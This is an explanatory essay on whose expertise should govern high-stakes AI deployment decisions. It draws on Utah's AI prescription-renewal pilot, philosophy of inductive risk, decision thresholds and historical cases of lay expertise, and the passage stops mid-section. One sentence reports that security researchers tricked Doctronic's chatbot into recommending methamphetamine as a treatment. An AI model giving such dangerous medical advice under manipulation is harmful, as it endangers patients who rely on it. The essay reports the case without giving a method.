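# Whose expertise should count when judging high-stakes AI deployment decisions

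## What is being decided and who claims a say

Organisations now use AI systems where a mistake can cause someone to lose their health, liberty or income. Before an organisation deploys such a system, somebody has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The people who build and study AI, the people who already do the work the system will take on, and the public all claim authority over that judgment. They disagree about what the system will do and about whose opinion should settle the matter.

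In January 2026, Utah agreed to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state that they had heard of the agreement only once the system was live. They said that people with medical backgrounds should review every such proposal beforehand and that the state should suspend the programme. The state's licensing division (DOPL) and AI office (OAIP) declined the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

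The officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. So both sides accepted that clinicians should have some input. They disagreed about which clinicians to consult, who should pick them, and what should happen when they object.

### What the decision contains

A *deployment decision* is the decision whether, where, for whom and under what conditions to put an AI system into use. "Is the AI good enough?" is only a fragment of that. Under the statute that the Utah Legislature (2024) passed, an agreement like Doctronic's has to fix limits on the system's use (the number and types of users, for instance, or the area), along with safeguards, disclosures to consumers and reporting. More generally, whoever decides needs answers to questions like these:

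- Which system, doing which tasks? Permission in Utah extends to one company, one product and one set of tasks, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain. A rival with a similar chatbot gets nothing from it.
- In what setting? A chatbot that a nurse supervises on a ward and the same chatbot on a patient's phone at midnight are, for this purpose, different deployments.
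- Who will use it?
- Whom will it act on? These are the *affected people*. A Utah patient renewing a prescription is a user and an affected person at once. A job applicant whom an AI filters out may never learn that the system exists.
- What safeguards stand between an error and a person? A doctor who takes over the unclear cases would be one.
- What would make someone stop it, and who is that someone? Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), either the office or the company can end the arrangement at any time and for any reason. That is a right to stop, which is weaker than a stated condition for stopping, since the holder may never use it.

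Several organisations usually contribute to a deployment decision. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, separates the *developer*, who creates a system, from the *deployer*, who implements it in a product or service. The deployer decides to use the system but rarely makes all the choices behind it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that others may already have made many important choices, and that the effects of some appear only in real use. In Utah, Doctronic decided to offer the service, and a state regulator separately decided to allow it.

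Discussions of AI deployment tend to skip the question of whether to deploy at all. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record the physician assistant James Sutton remarking at a June board meeting that the focus had started as "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this". *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI projects meant to do social good. It recommends involving affected people before the design is fixed and giving them a role in deciding whether the system should exist, since that has already been decided by the final evaluation.

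Even the description of a deployment setting depends on who supplies it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) sets out a method for writing that description before anyone tests the system. The people who should inform the description include those who decide whether to adopt the system, those who will use or be accountable for the evaluation's findings, and those who stand to gain or lose power depending on the criteria chosen.

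### What makes a decision high-stakes

Governments mostly define high-stakes AI by listing its uses. The American federal memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, has a category called "high-impact AI". According to the policy consultancy ML Strategies (2025), it covers AI whose output is the basis for decisions about civil rights, education, housing, credit, employment, or health and safety, among other things. The law firm Wiley explains in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* that federal agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, and safely discontinue any that do not comply. The European Union's AI Act has a comparable list that includes employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, though the National Law Review reports that lawmakers have postponed the related duties until 2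 December 2027.

Lists are easy to apply but rather blunt. Utah has approved an AI that diagnoses mild acne and treats it with creams. That is health care, so it falls under the American heading, but most mistakes there would do little harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has a rule of thumb that handles the case better. The office is more reluctant to run a test, and asks for stronger evidence first, when an error could do damage that is more serious or harder to reverse. But someone has to judge each time how bad a given harm is, and testing the software can't determine that.

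The stakes also depend on how heavily people rely on the output. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the memorandum applies where the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. The same model could therefore count as high-impact when it sends a refill straight to the pharmacy, but not when it drafts a note for a doctor to consider. A doctor who approves whatever appears on the screen relies on it just as heavily, however, so a human signature does not lower the stakes by itself. A reasonable way to combine these tests is to use the list to flag deployments, then base the level of scrutiny on severity, reversibility and reliance.

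### The three groups

*Technical AI experts* build, test or study AI systems. They know how the software behaves over many test cases and where it tends to break, but they typically lack a practical understanding of the work the system would do. Many work for a company that wants to sell the system, but others make their name by breaking it, so technical experts are not uniformly in favour of deployment. About a month before the board's letter, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, security researchers announced that they had tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into recommending methamphetamine as a treatment, although the Utah service has some safeguards of its own.

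*Domain practitioners*, such as doctors, teachers and caseworkers, do that work and know the parts of it that outsiders leave out. For example, the Utah board wrote that renewing a prescription, which looks clerical, calls for a fresh assessment each time, in which the clinician may adjust the dose or catch a side effect or a new drug interaction. It said patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Busy doctors may not always do all this when they approve a refill, and the board gave no figures on how often they do. Practitioners want good outcomes for the people they serve, but they also want to keep their role and their income.

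Domain experts have a weakness that mirrors the engineers'. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of projects on large language models, describes some who struggled to help write evaluation criteria because they had a limited grasp of AI concepts. It recommends training so that practitioners can question a system's goals and recognise the limits of their own contribution.

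*The public* means citizens in general, who pay for the system, live with its results, and have views on what matters, such as how much risk is worth a cheaper refill. Affected people are a smaller group with more specific knowledge. Someone who lives hours from a clinic knows things about going without a prescription that a programmer or doctor may not. Utah officials invoked such people when they argued that AI would save patients money and time, especially in rural areas short of physicians.

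Members of the public may not agree with one another, though. The licensing board has two public members, who are not clinicians. Neither signed the letter, based on a comparison of the signatures with the March roster in the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Yet the consumer group Public Citizen (2026), which counts more than a million members and supporters, wrote to the AI office in support of suspending the programme. Neither the board's public members nor Public Citizen necessarily speaks for the patients who would use the programme.

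The groups also overlap. One of Doctronic's founders is a doctor, and one physician on the board did not sign the letter. A person's group gives a rough idea of what they know, but is a less reliable guide to what they will conclude.

### Knowing better and having the last word

"Authority" covers two things that people often confuse. One is *epistemic authority*, a claim to be believed on a question because one is better placed to know the answer. If a mechanic inspects a car's brakes and says they have about two months left, an owner who can't tell a worn pad from a new one should believe the mechanic.

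It doesn't follow that the mechanic may replace the brakes. The owner might be about to scrap the car, or be short of money. The right to decide what happens is called *decision authority*, and someone who knows less than their advisers can hold it. It doesn't always belong to the owner. An official inspector can order the car off the road because bad brakes endanger other people.

In Utah the two sides talked past each other. The medical board cited its "decades of medical experience" to argue that it knew better. The Department of Commerce praised that expertise but said that the board serves "in an advisory capacity", while the AI office keeps "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot". The board could be right about the medicine and the department right about who decides. But the department also attributed the board's concerns to "misperceptions" about how the pilot worked, in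 a statement reported in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). That is a factual claim, and the power to decide is not evidence for it.

According to Holst and Molander's *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, the political philosopher David Estlund argues that rule by experts cannot be acceptable to all citizens, because they will unavoidably disagree about who the experts are. But Holst and Molander also argue that modern democracies can hardly make rational policy without relying on people who know more than most, and that the difficulty of drawing a line between experts and everyone else does not mean there is no line. Together, these arguments imply that someone who answers to the public should decide, and that this person must find out who knows what.

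### Authority is relative, expertise has a floor

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of epistemic authority. Under this definition, person A is an authority for person S in a given domain, at a given time and relative to one of S's goals (such as getting a true answer) if two conditions hold. S must correctly believe that A is able and prepared to help S reach that goal, and A's ability must come from being in a substantially better position than S in that domain.

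Authority is always authority for someone. A medical student is an authority on drug interactions for a software engineer, but not for a pharmacist. Authority is also limited to a domain, so a doctor's authority on side effects doesn't extend to a language model's error rates. It can expire, which matters when a product changes with every update. And an authority must be willing to help. KUER noted that the department's reply left out the medical reviewers' overall conclusions. Those reviewers may have been excellent authorities for the officials who consulted them, but they were of little use to the board or anyone else in Utah trying to judge the pilot.

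Jäger's requirement that S *recognise* the authority is more awkward, because it means that someone who knows better has no authority if nobody has noticed them. Lange also describes accounts that require only that the person really does know better. These seem more suitable for someone organising a decision, because the people nobody has noticed may be the ones they need to find.

An authority need only know substantially more than *you*, while an expert must meet a threshold that doesn't depend on who is asking. Holst and Molander draw on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, for whom an expert must have more true beliefs in a domain, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. This requirement is comparative, but the expert must also possess "a substantial body of truths" and be able to use it to answer new questions. Someone who knows marginally more than others about trivia doesn't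 qualify, even if the others know nothing.

There can therefore be authorities where there are no experts. When Utah began its programme, no other state had let an AI handle prescription renewals. There were experts on prescribing and experts on language models, but hardly anyone knew much about the combination. Officials could easily find people who knew more than they did, and such people deserve a hearing, but it is easy to know more than someone who knows very little.

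AI developers often use the word "expert" loosely. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers on machine-learning systems that refer to experts. The papers often left expertise undefined and rarely drew on knowledge from outside formal education and professional certification. Díaz and Smith add that the label confers power, since it marks whose knowledge a system should treat as correct. A patient with twenty years' experience of a chronic illness might pass Goldman's threshold on some questions and still never be consulted.

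### Two dangers

*Technologist overreach* happens when others treat technical AI experts, or the experts treat themselves, as authorities on questions outside their expertise. Utah's AI prescription-renewal programme gave grounds for this worry. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. The licensing board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking personally, summed up the message to doctors as "you don't have a say in it". But the clinical review before launch is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that engineers alone decided which drugs a machine could safely renew.

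*Domain-expert capture* is the biasing of a decision towards practitioners' own interests or settled doctrine, or towards whoever pays them. One of the licensing board's public members, a historian, wrote in Deseret News (2026) that AI could create a new sector that competes with doctors and reduces the profession's profits. That establishes only a motive, since, as Holst and Molander point out, an expert with an interest in a statement being true may still be correct. Capture can also favour AI companies. Doctronic has physicians on its own staff, so a clinician's approval is not automatically independent.

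Guarding against either danger tends to make the other more likely. If Utah limits doctors' role because it worries they will protect their trade, questions about side effects are left to people who understand the software. If it gives the licensing board a veto because it worries about engineers making medical judgments, a group whose members may lose business decides whether a competitor can operate. In both cases, the people with the relevant knowledge also have a stake in the decision, so a rule that excludes them for their stake also excludes their knowledge.

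The historian on the board thought the state was wrong to leave the board out until the pilot had begun, but also that the board overreacted by trying to stop a supervised trial before it could produce evidence. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office to discuss proposals. Meanwhile, the programme has grown. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reported three new pilots in October. The working group brings in doctors' knowledge earlier, but officials can still overrule doctors' objections.

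## Splitting the decision into questions of fact and questions of value

People who disagree about what matters often end up arguing about the evidence instead. Mills, in *The Role of Judgment and Deliberation in Science-Based Policy*, describes this happening during the coronavirus pandemic. Opponents of lockdowns could have objected only that the restrictions took away too much liberty, but they also insisted there was no evidence the restrictions worked. Many supporters talked as if the evidence alone determined the right policy. Mills argues that both sides assumed proper science would leave no room for disagreement.

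The Utah dispute may have been partly like this. The licensing board and the state argued about what a renewal involves and how the pilot worked, which are questions of fact. But studying the pilot more closely could not settle how many missed side effects Utah should accept so that patients far from a clinic can get their pills.

It helps, then, to break "should we deploy this?" into smaller questions and to ask what would settle each one. For a system that renews prescriptions, some of them would be:

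| Question | About | Best placed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the software renew a drug it should have stopped? Can a user trick it? | The system | Technical AI experts |
| How many patients have a new symptom or a new drug when a refill falls due? | The setting | Doctors and pharmacists |
| What do patients do now when they can't get an appointment? | The setting | Affected people, and those who treat them |
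| How many missed side effects are acceptable for each patient who no longer runs out of pills? | The trade-off | The public, or someone who answers to it |

Few of these questions belong to one group alone. Technical experts can count wrong renewals only after clinicians have said which renewals were wrong. In Mills's example, a physicist is the right person to judge the data of nuclear physics, but a good decision on whether to build a nuclear power plant also needs engineers, lawyers, economists, elected officials and people who live nearby. Most of these people are experts in something other than nuclear physics.

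Some everyday questions combine the questions of fact and value in the table. A plain yes to "is it safe?" combines an error rate, a guess about the deployment setting and a view on how much harm is tolerable. A listener who disagrees can't tell which of the three to dispute.

### How sure is sure enough

The trade-off also affects how much evidence to require. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject a hypothesis, which is a central part of science. Because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, whoever accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Evidence that is good enough to pass a batch of belt buckles would be far too weak to approve a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient.

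Rudner thought statisticians were already doing this without much reflection. When researchers test at the conventional 5 per cent level, they set how often they will accept reporting an effect that isn't there. He quotes a textbook's concession that there is nothing sacred about the figure.

Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*, a term that Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* traces to Carl Hempel. In a deployment decision, it is the risk of acting on a wrong conclusion, such as "this chatbot rarely gives dangerous advice".

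The amount of testing needed can depend heavily on how much certainty is required. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test result should change a tester's mind. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer either once in 100 prompts, which would be unacceptable, or once in 200, which would be tolerable. If it gives none in 138 prompts, the odds that it is the worse model fall by half. Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean prompts and, by the same formula, cutting them a hundredfold takes about 915.

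The number of test prompts needed depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a tester starts with even odds that a model is the worse or the better of two. If releasing the worse model would be ten times as bad as holding back the better one, the tester can stop after 458 clean results. If it would be a hundred times as bad, the tester needs 915. Two competent testers could therefore look at the same 500 clean results and disagree about release without either having made a technical mistake.

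### Could experts just report the probability?

One response is to have experts report how likely something is and let others decide what to do about it. Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) defends this position against Rudner. A laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine, finds no live virus, and estimates the probability that the whole batch is good. A doctor wants to inoculate a child with it, and a vet wants to inoculate a pet monkey. If the laboratory "accepts" the batch, it imposes one standard of proof on both, and a standard strict enough for children is needlessly strict for monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that the laboratory should give both the same probability and let each weigh it against their own stakes.

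This is good advice for AI developers, whose products also end up in more places than they can foresee. A developer who certifies a model as "safe" makes a single decision for very different uses, such as a supervised hospital ward and someone using the model alone on a phone at night. If the developer reports error rates instead, each deployer can decide whether the model is safe enough for its own use.

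Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he listed the objection among the most serious against his view and acknowledged that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

Douglas's answer to Jeffrey seems stronger because it does not depend on the philosophy of probability. Scientists take inductive risks long before they have a probability to report. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years, and regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists have examined the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper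 industry in 1990. They counted a different number of tumours each time.

Pathologists had to decide how to classify the borderline slides. Calling them healthy makes dioxin look safer than it may be and risks weak regulation, while calling them cancerous risks needless cost to industry. The usual remedy is to hide which rats received the chemical, but at the higher doses the livers showed other damage that pathologists would recognise. As Douglas recounts, the 1990 reading of the slides led Maine to relax its rules. A legislator who received only the final cancer rate would not have known that it depended on this choice.

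AI evaluations have the same weak point. A claim that a system catches 90 per cent of ill patients depends on how reviewers decided which past patients were ill. If they also count doubtful cases as ill, and the system tends to miss those cases, its score falls even though the software hasn't changed.

Douglas limits how values may influence experts' findings by distinguishing a direct role for values from an indirect one. Values may affect only how much evidence experts demand, given what would follow from each mistake. They may not stand in for evidence, so a pathologist's wish that dioxin were harmless is no evidence about a slide. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas also gives a practical reason not to leave this judgment to an outside overseer, which is that the people doing the research may be the only ones who know where errors could arise. Before the first atomic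 test in 1945, it took physicists to realize that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and one of them, Hans Bethe, to work out that the chance was negligible.

The debate continues. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele argues that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but that its conclusion holds for scientists who advise policymakers. The philosopher Brian MacGillivray defends value-free risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) reply in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that MacGillivray's criticisms do defeat some versions of the argument, but that research still involves trade-offs no formal method can resolve.

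Someone organising a deployment decision can combine Jeffrey's and Douglas's views more easily than this history suggests. Experts should report probabilities rather than verdicts, as Jeffrey wanted, and list the judgment calls behind them: how they labelled doubtful cases, which data they threw out, and which way each choice pushed the result. The list lets other people object to those choices, though the probabilities still aren't free of values.

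### The threshold

Given a probability, one line of algebra links costs to action. Suppose software estimates that a patient has a probability *p* of being ill, and someone must decide whether to raise an alert. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed illness.

- An alert is a mistake if the patient is well, which has probability 1 − *p*. Its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false.
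- Silence is a mistake if the patient is ill. Its expected cost is *p* × C_miss.

The alert is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, so when (1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss. Rearranged, that gives the rule:

***p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)**

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. To check this, imagine ten patients who each have a 10 per cent chance of being ill. Sending alerts for all ten would produce about nine false alarms, and sending none would produce about one miss. One miss is as bad as nine false alarms, so the two policies are equally bad.

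Institutions already behave roughly this way. Douglas points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and courts accept that some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same rule to donated kidneys. A model estimates the probability that a kidney should be allocated in the normal order instead of skipping patients higher on the list. The study tries several values for how bad it is to wrongly take a kidney out of order, relative to wrongly keeping it in order. If it is nine times as bad, the kidney stays in order when the probability is at least 10 per cent. If it is half as bad, the value used for the main results, the probability must be at least two-thirds. A kidney with a probability of 40 per cent would therefore go to different people under these two values, and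 kidney data can't determine which value is right.

The rule doesn't require anyone to put a price on a life, because it uses only the ratio of the costs. Each cost must be measured relative to the correct decision for that patient, so if treatment has side effects, C_miss is the harm of a miss minus the harm of treating. The software's probabilities must also be *calibrated*, meaning that about one in ten of the patients it rates at 10 per cent are ill. If only one in fifty is, a threshold of 0.1 will produce far more false alarms than anyone agreed to.

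Sometimes nobody has a defensible probability, as may happen with a product that has no track record. Jeffrey discusses a rule for such cases called *minimax*, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He found it too pessimistic as a general policy but sensible on some occasions, though he could not say which. Jeffrey remarks that a skater who doubts the ice cannot arrange to fall in only part way, but an organisation deploying software it doubts can often limit the harm by starting with fifty patients and a nurse who checks everything.

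### An invented alert system

This example and its numbers are invented. A hospital has software that estimates each patient's probability of having a serious infection and alerts a nurse when the estimate passes a cut-off. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have such an infection. The hospital is choosing between two cut-offs.

| | Setting A (low cut-off) | Setting B (high cut-off) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients caught | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
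| Ill patients missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 180 (20% of the 900 who are well) | 45 (5% of the 900) |
| Patients sorted correctly | 81% | 91.5% |

Setting A misses 30 fewer ill patients than setting B and raises 135 more false alarms. That is 4.5 extra false alarms for each extra patient caught, so A is better only if a miss is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, A's mistakes are as bad as 270 false alarms and B's are as bad as 405. If a miss is twice as bad, the totals are 200 and 125, so B is better.

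The threshold rule gives the same answer. A flags 165 patients that B does not, and 30 of them (18 per cent) are ill. When a miss is 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5.5, also 18 per cent.

A buyer who looked only at the bottom row of the table would choose B. Overall accuracy gives equal weight to a missed infection and a wasted trip to the bedside, so a buyer who ranks products by accuracy has taken a position on the moral question, probably without noticing.

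Different people supply the numbers:

- **The 90 and 20 per cent (and B's 60 and 5).** Technical experts measure these, using past patients whom clinicians have labelled ill or well.
- **The 100 ill patients in 1,000.** This comes from the hospital's own records and staff, and it matters a great deal. On a ward where only 20 in 1,000 are ill, the same software would raise 24.5 extra false alarms for each extra patient caught.
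- **What a miss does.** Doctors know how often a late diagnosis ends badly.
- **What a false alarm does.** Nurses know how long a check takes and what they leave undone meanwhile. Patients know what it's like to be woken for one. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) adds a slower cost, which is that false alarms may lead people to stop trusting the system.
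- **Whether a miss is more than 4.5 times as bad.** No group can measure this.

The figure of 4.5 is technical, since it is 135 divided by 30, but whether a miss is worse than 4.5 false alarms is a question of value. Suppose doctors establish that one miss in ten leads to a death that an alert would have prevented, and nurses report that each false alarm takes 20 minutes. Then choosing A over B saves three lives and takes 45 hours of nursing time, and almost everyone would choose A. If only one miss in a thousand is fatal, the same 45 hours give a 3 per cent chance of saving one life. People who agree on every fact could disagree about whether to choose A then, especially if the hours come out of other patients' care. Better facts don't replace the moral question, but they can make it easy to answer, so it is worth getting them before convening anyone to debate it.

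The public only has to judge whether the ratio should be above or below 4.5, after hearing what each mistake does to a person. Whether trained ethicists would judge this better than anyone else is a separate dispute.

In practice, whoever ships the software with a default cut-off often answers the question for everybody. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) criticizes evaluators for commonly assuming a fixed cut-off, even though the right one is often uncertain in health care and criminal justice. A hospital can ask the supplier how many misses and false alarms the software produces at several cut-offs, preferably measured on patients like its own. Jeffrey gave the vaccine laboratory the same advice.

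### Who chose the question?

This assumes that the decision is about misses and false alarms. The sociologist of science Brian Wynne would ask who decided that. Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, argues that when the public and experts disagree about a technology, the public is often objecting that experts and officials have already settled that risk is the issue. In his view, the two sides usually aren't giving rival answers to "what are the risks?" Once experts and officials have called something a "risk issue", anyone who still objects looks ignorant of the science, when their worry may be about having to depend on an institution they don't trust.

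In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans want to disentangle expertise from political rights in technical decisions. Wynne objects that the scientific and political parts of these decisions shape each other from the start. On this view, splitting questions of fact from questions of value does harm because officials then present the result as pure science, and nobody has to answer for the values inside it. Jasanoff and Simmet (2017) similarly argue in *No funeral bells* that societies produce their knowledge and norms together, so a dispute over public facts is never only about facts.

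The invented hospital illustrates their point. Its table has no row for a patient who doesn't want software watching them, or for a nurse who suspects that managers will use the alert log to rate staff. It also leaves out what else the money could have bought, such as another night nurse. Even a perfectly fair debate about the 4.5 could miss all of these, because somebody left them out before it began. A member of Utah's licensing board made a similar complaint, pointing out that discussion had started with how to run the AI programme rather than whether to run it.

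Holst and Molander give the standard reply that facts and values can be entangled but still distinguishable. A government regulating a toxin has to decide which effects count as bad and how to weigh them against economic cost, but measuring those effects is then largely a technical job. Holst and Molander also grant that an expert's theoretical approach can frame a problem in a way that tacitly favours some values.

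The dioxin slides suggest that the word "largely" matters. By 1990 pathologists had a new, supposedly clearer system for classifying changes in rat livers, but the seven who applied it still had to settle cases by majority vote. Even so, disagreement over borderline slides is narrower than disagreement over everything, and comparing separate readings revealed it. Wynne also accepts that scientists know more than other people about technical questions within their training, but he disputes their right to choose the questions.

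That leaves room for a compromise, in which people split the decision but can reopen the split later. Suppose the hospital's nurses report after a month that alerts are pulling them away from patients whom the software never flags. The hospital adds harm to those patients to the cost of a false alarm, which raises C_false and weakens the case for setting A. The compromise handles this easily because the missing item was the same general kind of cost as the others.

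The patient who doesn't want to be monitored is harder to accommodate. The hospital could count the objection as one more drawback of an alert, but the patient may be saying that nobody should be monitored without consent, whatever the balance of benefits and harms. Reopening the question has to allow for changing it, for example from "Which cut-off should we use?" to "Who may refuse monitoring?"

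It also matters who may reopen the question of what belongs in the table. Wynne suggests that people tend to become less ready to question their own assumptions as they gain power. If that is even roughly right, the supplier and the hospital's managers are the least likely to notice what they left out, so giving only them the right to reopen the question would achieve little. Nurses and patients would need that right too, and they would need to be asked what belongs in the table before anyone collects the data for it.

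A group that dislikes the outcome could stall indefinitely by using its right to reopen the decision, and if the alerts do work, more infections would be missed with each month of delay. A hospital could limit this by reopening a decision only when someone raises something new, such as a harm that nobody had listed or a group that nobody had consulted.

The people running the process can reopen only the decisions they control. The team that tunes the software can change its cut-off in an afternoon. But a complaint that the hospital should have hired night nurses instead of buying the software has to reach whoever approves the budget, preferably before the contract is signed.

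## Finding everyone who has relevant knowledge

A hospital that wants nurses and patients to point out what its table omits has to decide which ones to ask, and whether anyone else has relevant knowledge. Job titles and degrees will identify only some of the people who do. Sociologists have closely studied two cases where credentials missed such people, one about sheep and one about AIDS drugs, and still disagree about what to conclude from them.

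### Contaminated sheep

In early May 1986, thunderstorms brought radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident down on the hills of Britain. The government said there was no risk to health. On 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found about 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram in lamb from the open hills of Cumbria in north-west England, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June the ministry banned farmers in the worst areas from moving or slaughtering sheep for three weeks. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, puts the number of affected farms at about 9,000, with more than four million sheep, a fifth of the national flock.

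Three weeks was a sensible figure if the scientists' assumptions were right. A lamb excretes about half the caesium in its body every 12 days, so if it stops eating more, a lamb at 1,500 should fall below 1,000 within about a week and below 500 within three. The scientists expected lambs to stop eating caesium because clay binds it and keeps it out of new grass. But their research was on lowland clay soils, and the fells are acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so roots take it up and lambs keep eating it. In July the ministry extended the ban indefinitely. Scientists took about two years to work out what had gone wrong, and the last restrictions ended in June 2012.

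Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* draws on interviews with Cumbrian hill farmers during the first years of the ban. Hill farmers have little valley grass, so they sell most of their lambs before it runs out. Officials advised them to keep the lambs longer on the valley pasture, which was less contaminated. One farmer said this would reduce the valley "to a desert in days", and others explained that it would also damage the next year's lamb crop. Some farmers who took the advice lost their compensation because they had not sold in time.

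The clearest example is an experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread different amounts on fenced plots to compare the sheep grazing on each. The farmers warned that fell sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, but later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

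Most of this evidence comes from the farmers. *Virtual diversity revisited* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2025) criticizes Wynne for giving no account of the scientists' experience. Nisbet, a radiation specialist, broadly agrees with Wynne about how the authorities behaved, but relies partly on Wynne's work for that view. The evidence that the three-week forecast failed, however, doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

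The farmers knew more than the scientists about sheep, grass and markets, but none of those Wynne quotes predicted that peat would keep the caesium in circulation. Ecologists may have known this. Some told Wynne afterwards that they had warned the government and that advisers with a physicist's outlook had ignored them. They said this with hindsight, and Wynne left the question for further research. If they were right, the ministry overlooked qualified scientists as well as farmers.

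The farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear plant on the nearby coast. Scientists said the isotopes ruled this out. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 is about ten to one in old contamination and about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout. The scientists later admitted that only about half the caesium was from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the Sellafield site. The farmers had no measurements and were reasoning mostly from the secrecy after the fire and the fact that the same officials had just been confidently wrong twice. That gave them good grounds to doubt the officials' assurances, but no way to work out how much caesium came from each source.

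### Measuring together

From August 1986 the ministry let farmers sell sheep from the restricted areas under a scheme called Mark and Release. A monitor held a detector against each live animal. Sheep over the limit got a paint mark, and nobody could slaughter them until they passed a later test.

Farmers gathered the sheep, watched the readings and talked about them with the monitoring teams. One told Wynne's interviewers that 13 or 14 sheep had failed, but only three failed when the same animals were checked again. Wynne thought that seeing results change like this weakened farmers' belief in official statements. Nisbet thinks that taking part in the measurements gave farmers back some dignity and control. Both could be right, because inconsistent readings discredit only someone who has claimed to be certain. Scientists from the local Institute of Terrestrial Ecology were open about what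 they didn't know, and farmers came to regard them as independent and trustworthy.

Trust only partly recovered, as farmers came to rely on scientists and officials they knew personally but never on the central ministry. Nisbet, who had worked on the problem as a scientist and so writes as a participant, credits the process with a good deal but also reports that the cooperation did not end the restrictions. In 1997 scientists asked farmers and other groups about alternatives, such as clean feed or a dose of Prussian Blue, a pigment that reduces how much caesium a sheep's gut absorbs. The farmers or the other groups rejected most of them, partly because customers valued upland lamb as a natural product.

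The restrictions ended after the Food Standards Agency, which had taken over responsibility for them, changed how it assessed the risk. Officials had been checking whether each sheep was above 1,000 becquerels per kilogram, a limit they had "retained without question" since the emergency. The agency instead estimated how much radiation people who ate a lot of this lamb would receive. The estimate was at most about 0.21 millisieverts a year, against a reference level of 1. More local knowledge alone would not have produced this change, because it took radiation specialists to propose it.

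### Patients who learned to argue about trials

Unlike the Cumbrian farmers, American AIDS activists learned to make their case in scientists' terms. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how they won credibility with researchers and officials and changed how medical research was done.

In the 1980s, AIDS was usually fatal and doctors had no effective treatment. When the government began testing drugs, many trials excluded patients who took other medicines, and some gave part of the group a placebo. In response, activists, many of them in the protest group ACT UP, taught themselves virology, statistics and the rules of drug approval. They read journals, went to conferences and asked sympathetic doctors to explain what they didn't understand. Researchers who had expected only slogans ended up discussing the trials' entry criteria with them.

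The activists also knew how people in the trials behaved, which many researchers didn't. Patients who thought they were dying had little reason to obey the rules. Some shared their pills so that everyone got at least some of the real drug. Others had capsules analysed to find out whether they were on the placebo, or took forbidden medicines and lied about it. A strict trial could therefore produce worse data than a lenient one, which let activists argue that humane trials would also be better science. Some statisticians already wanted trials closer to ordinary medical practice.

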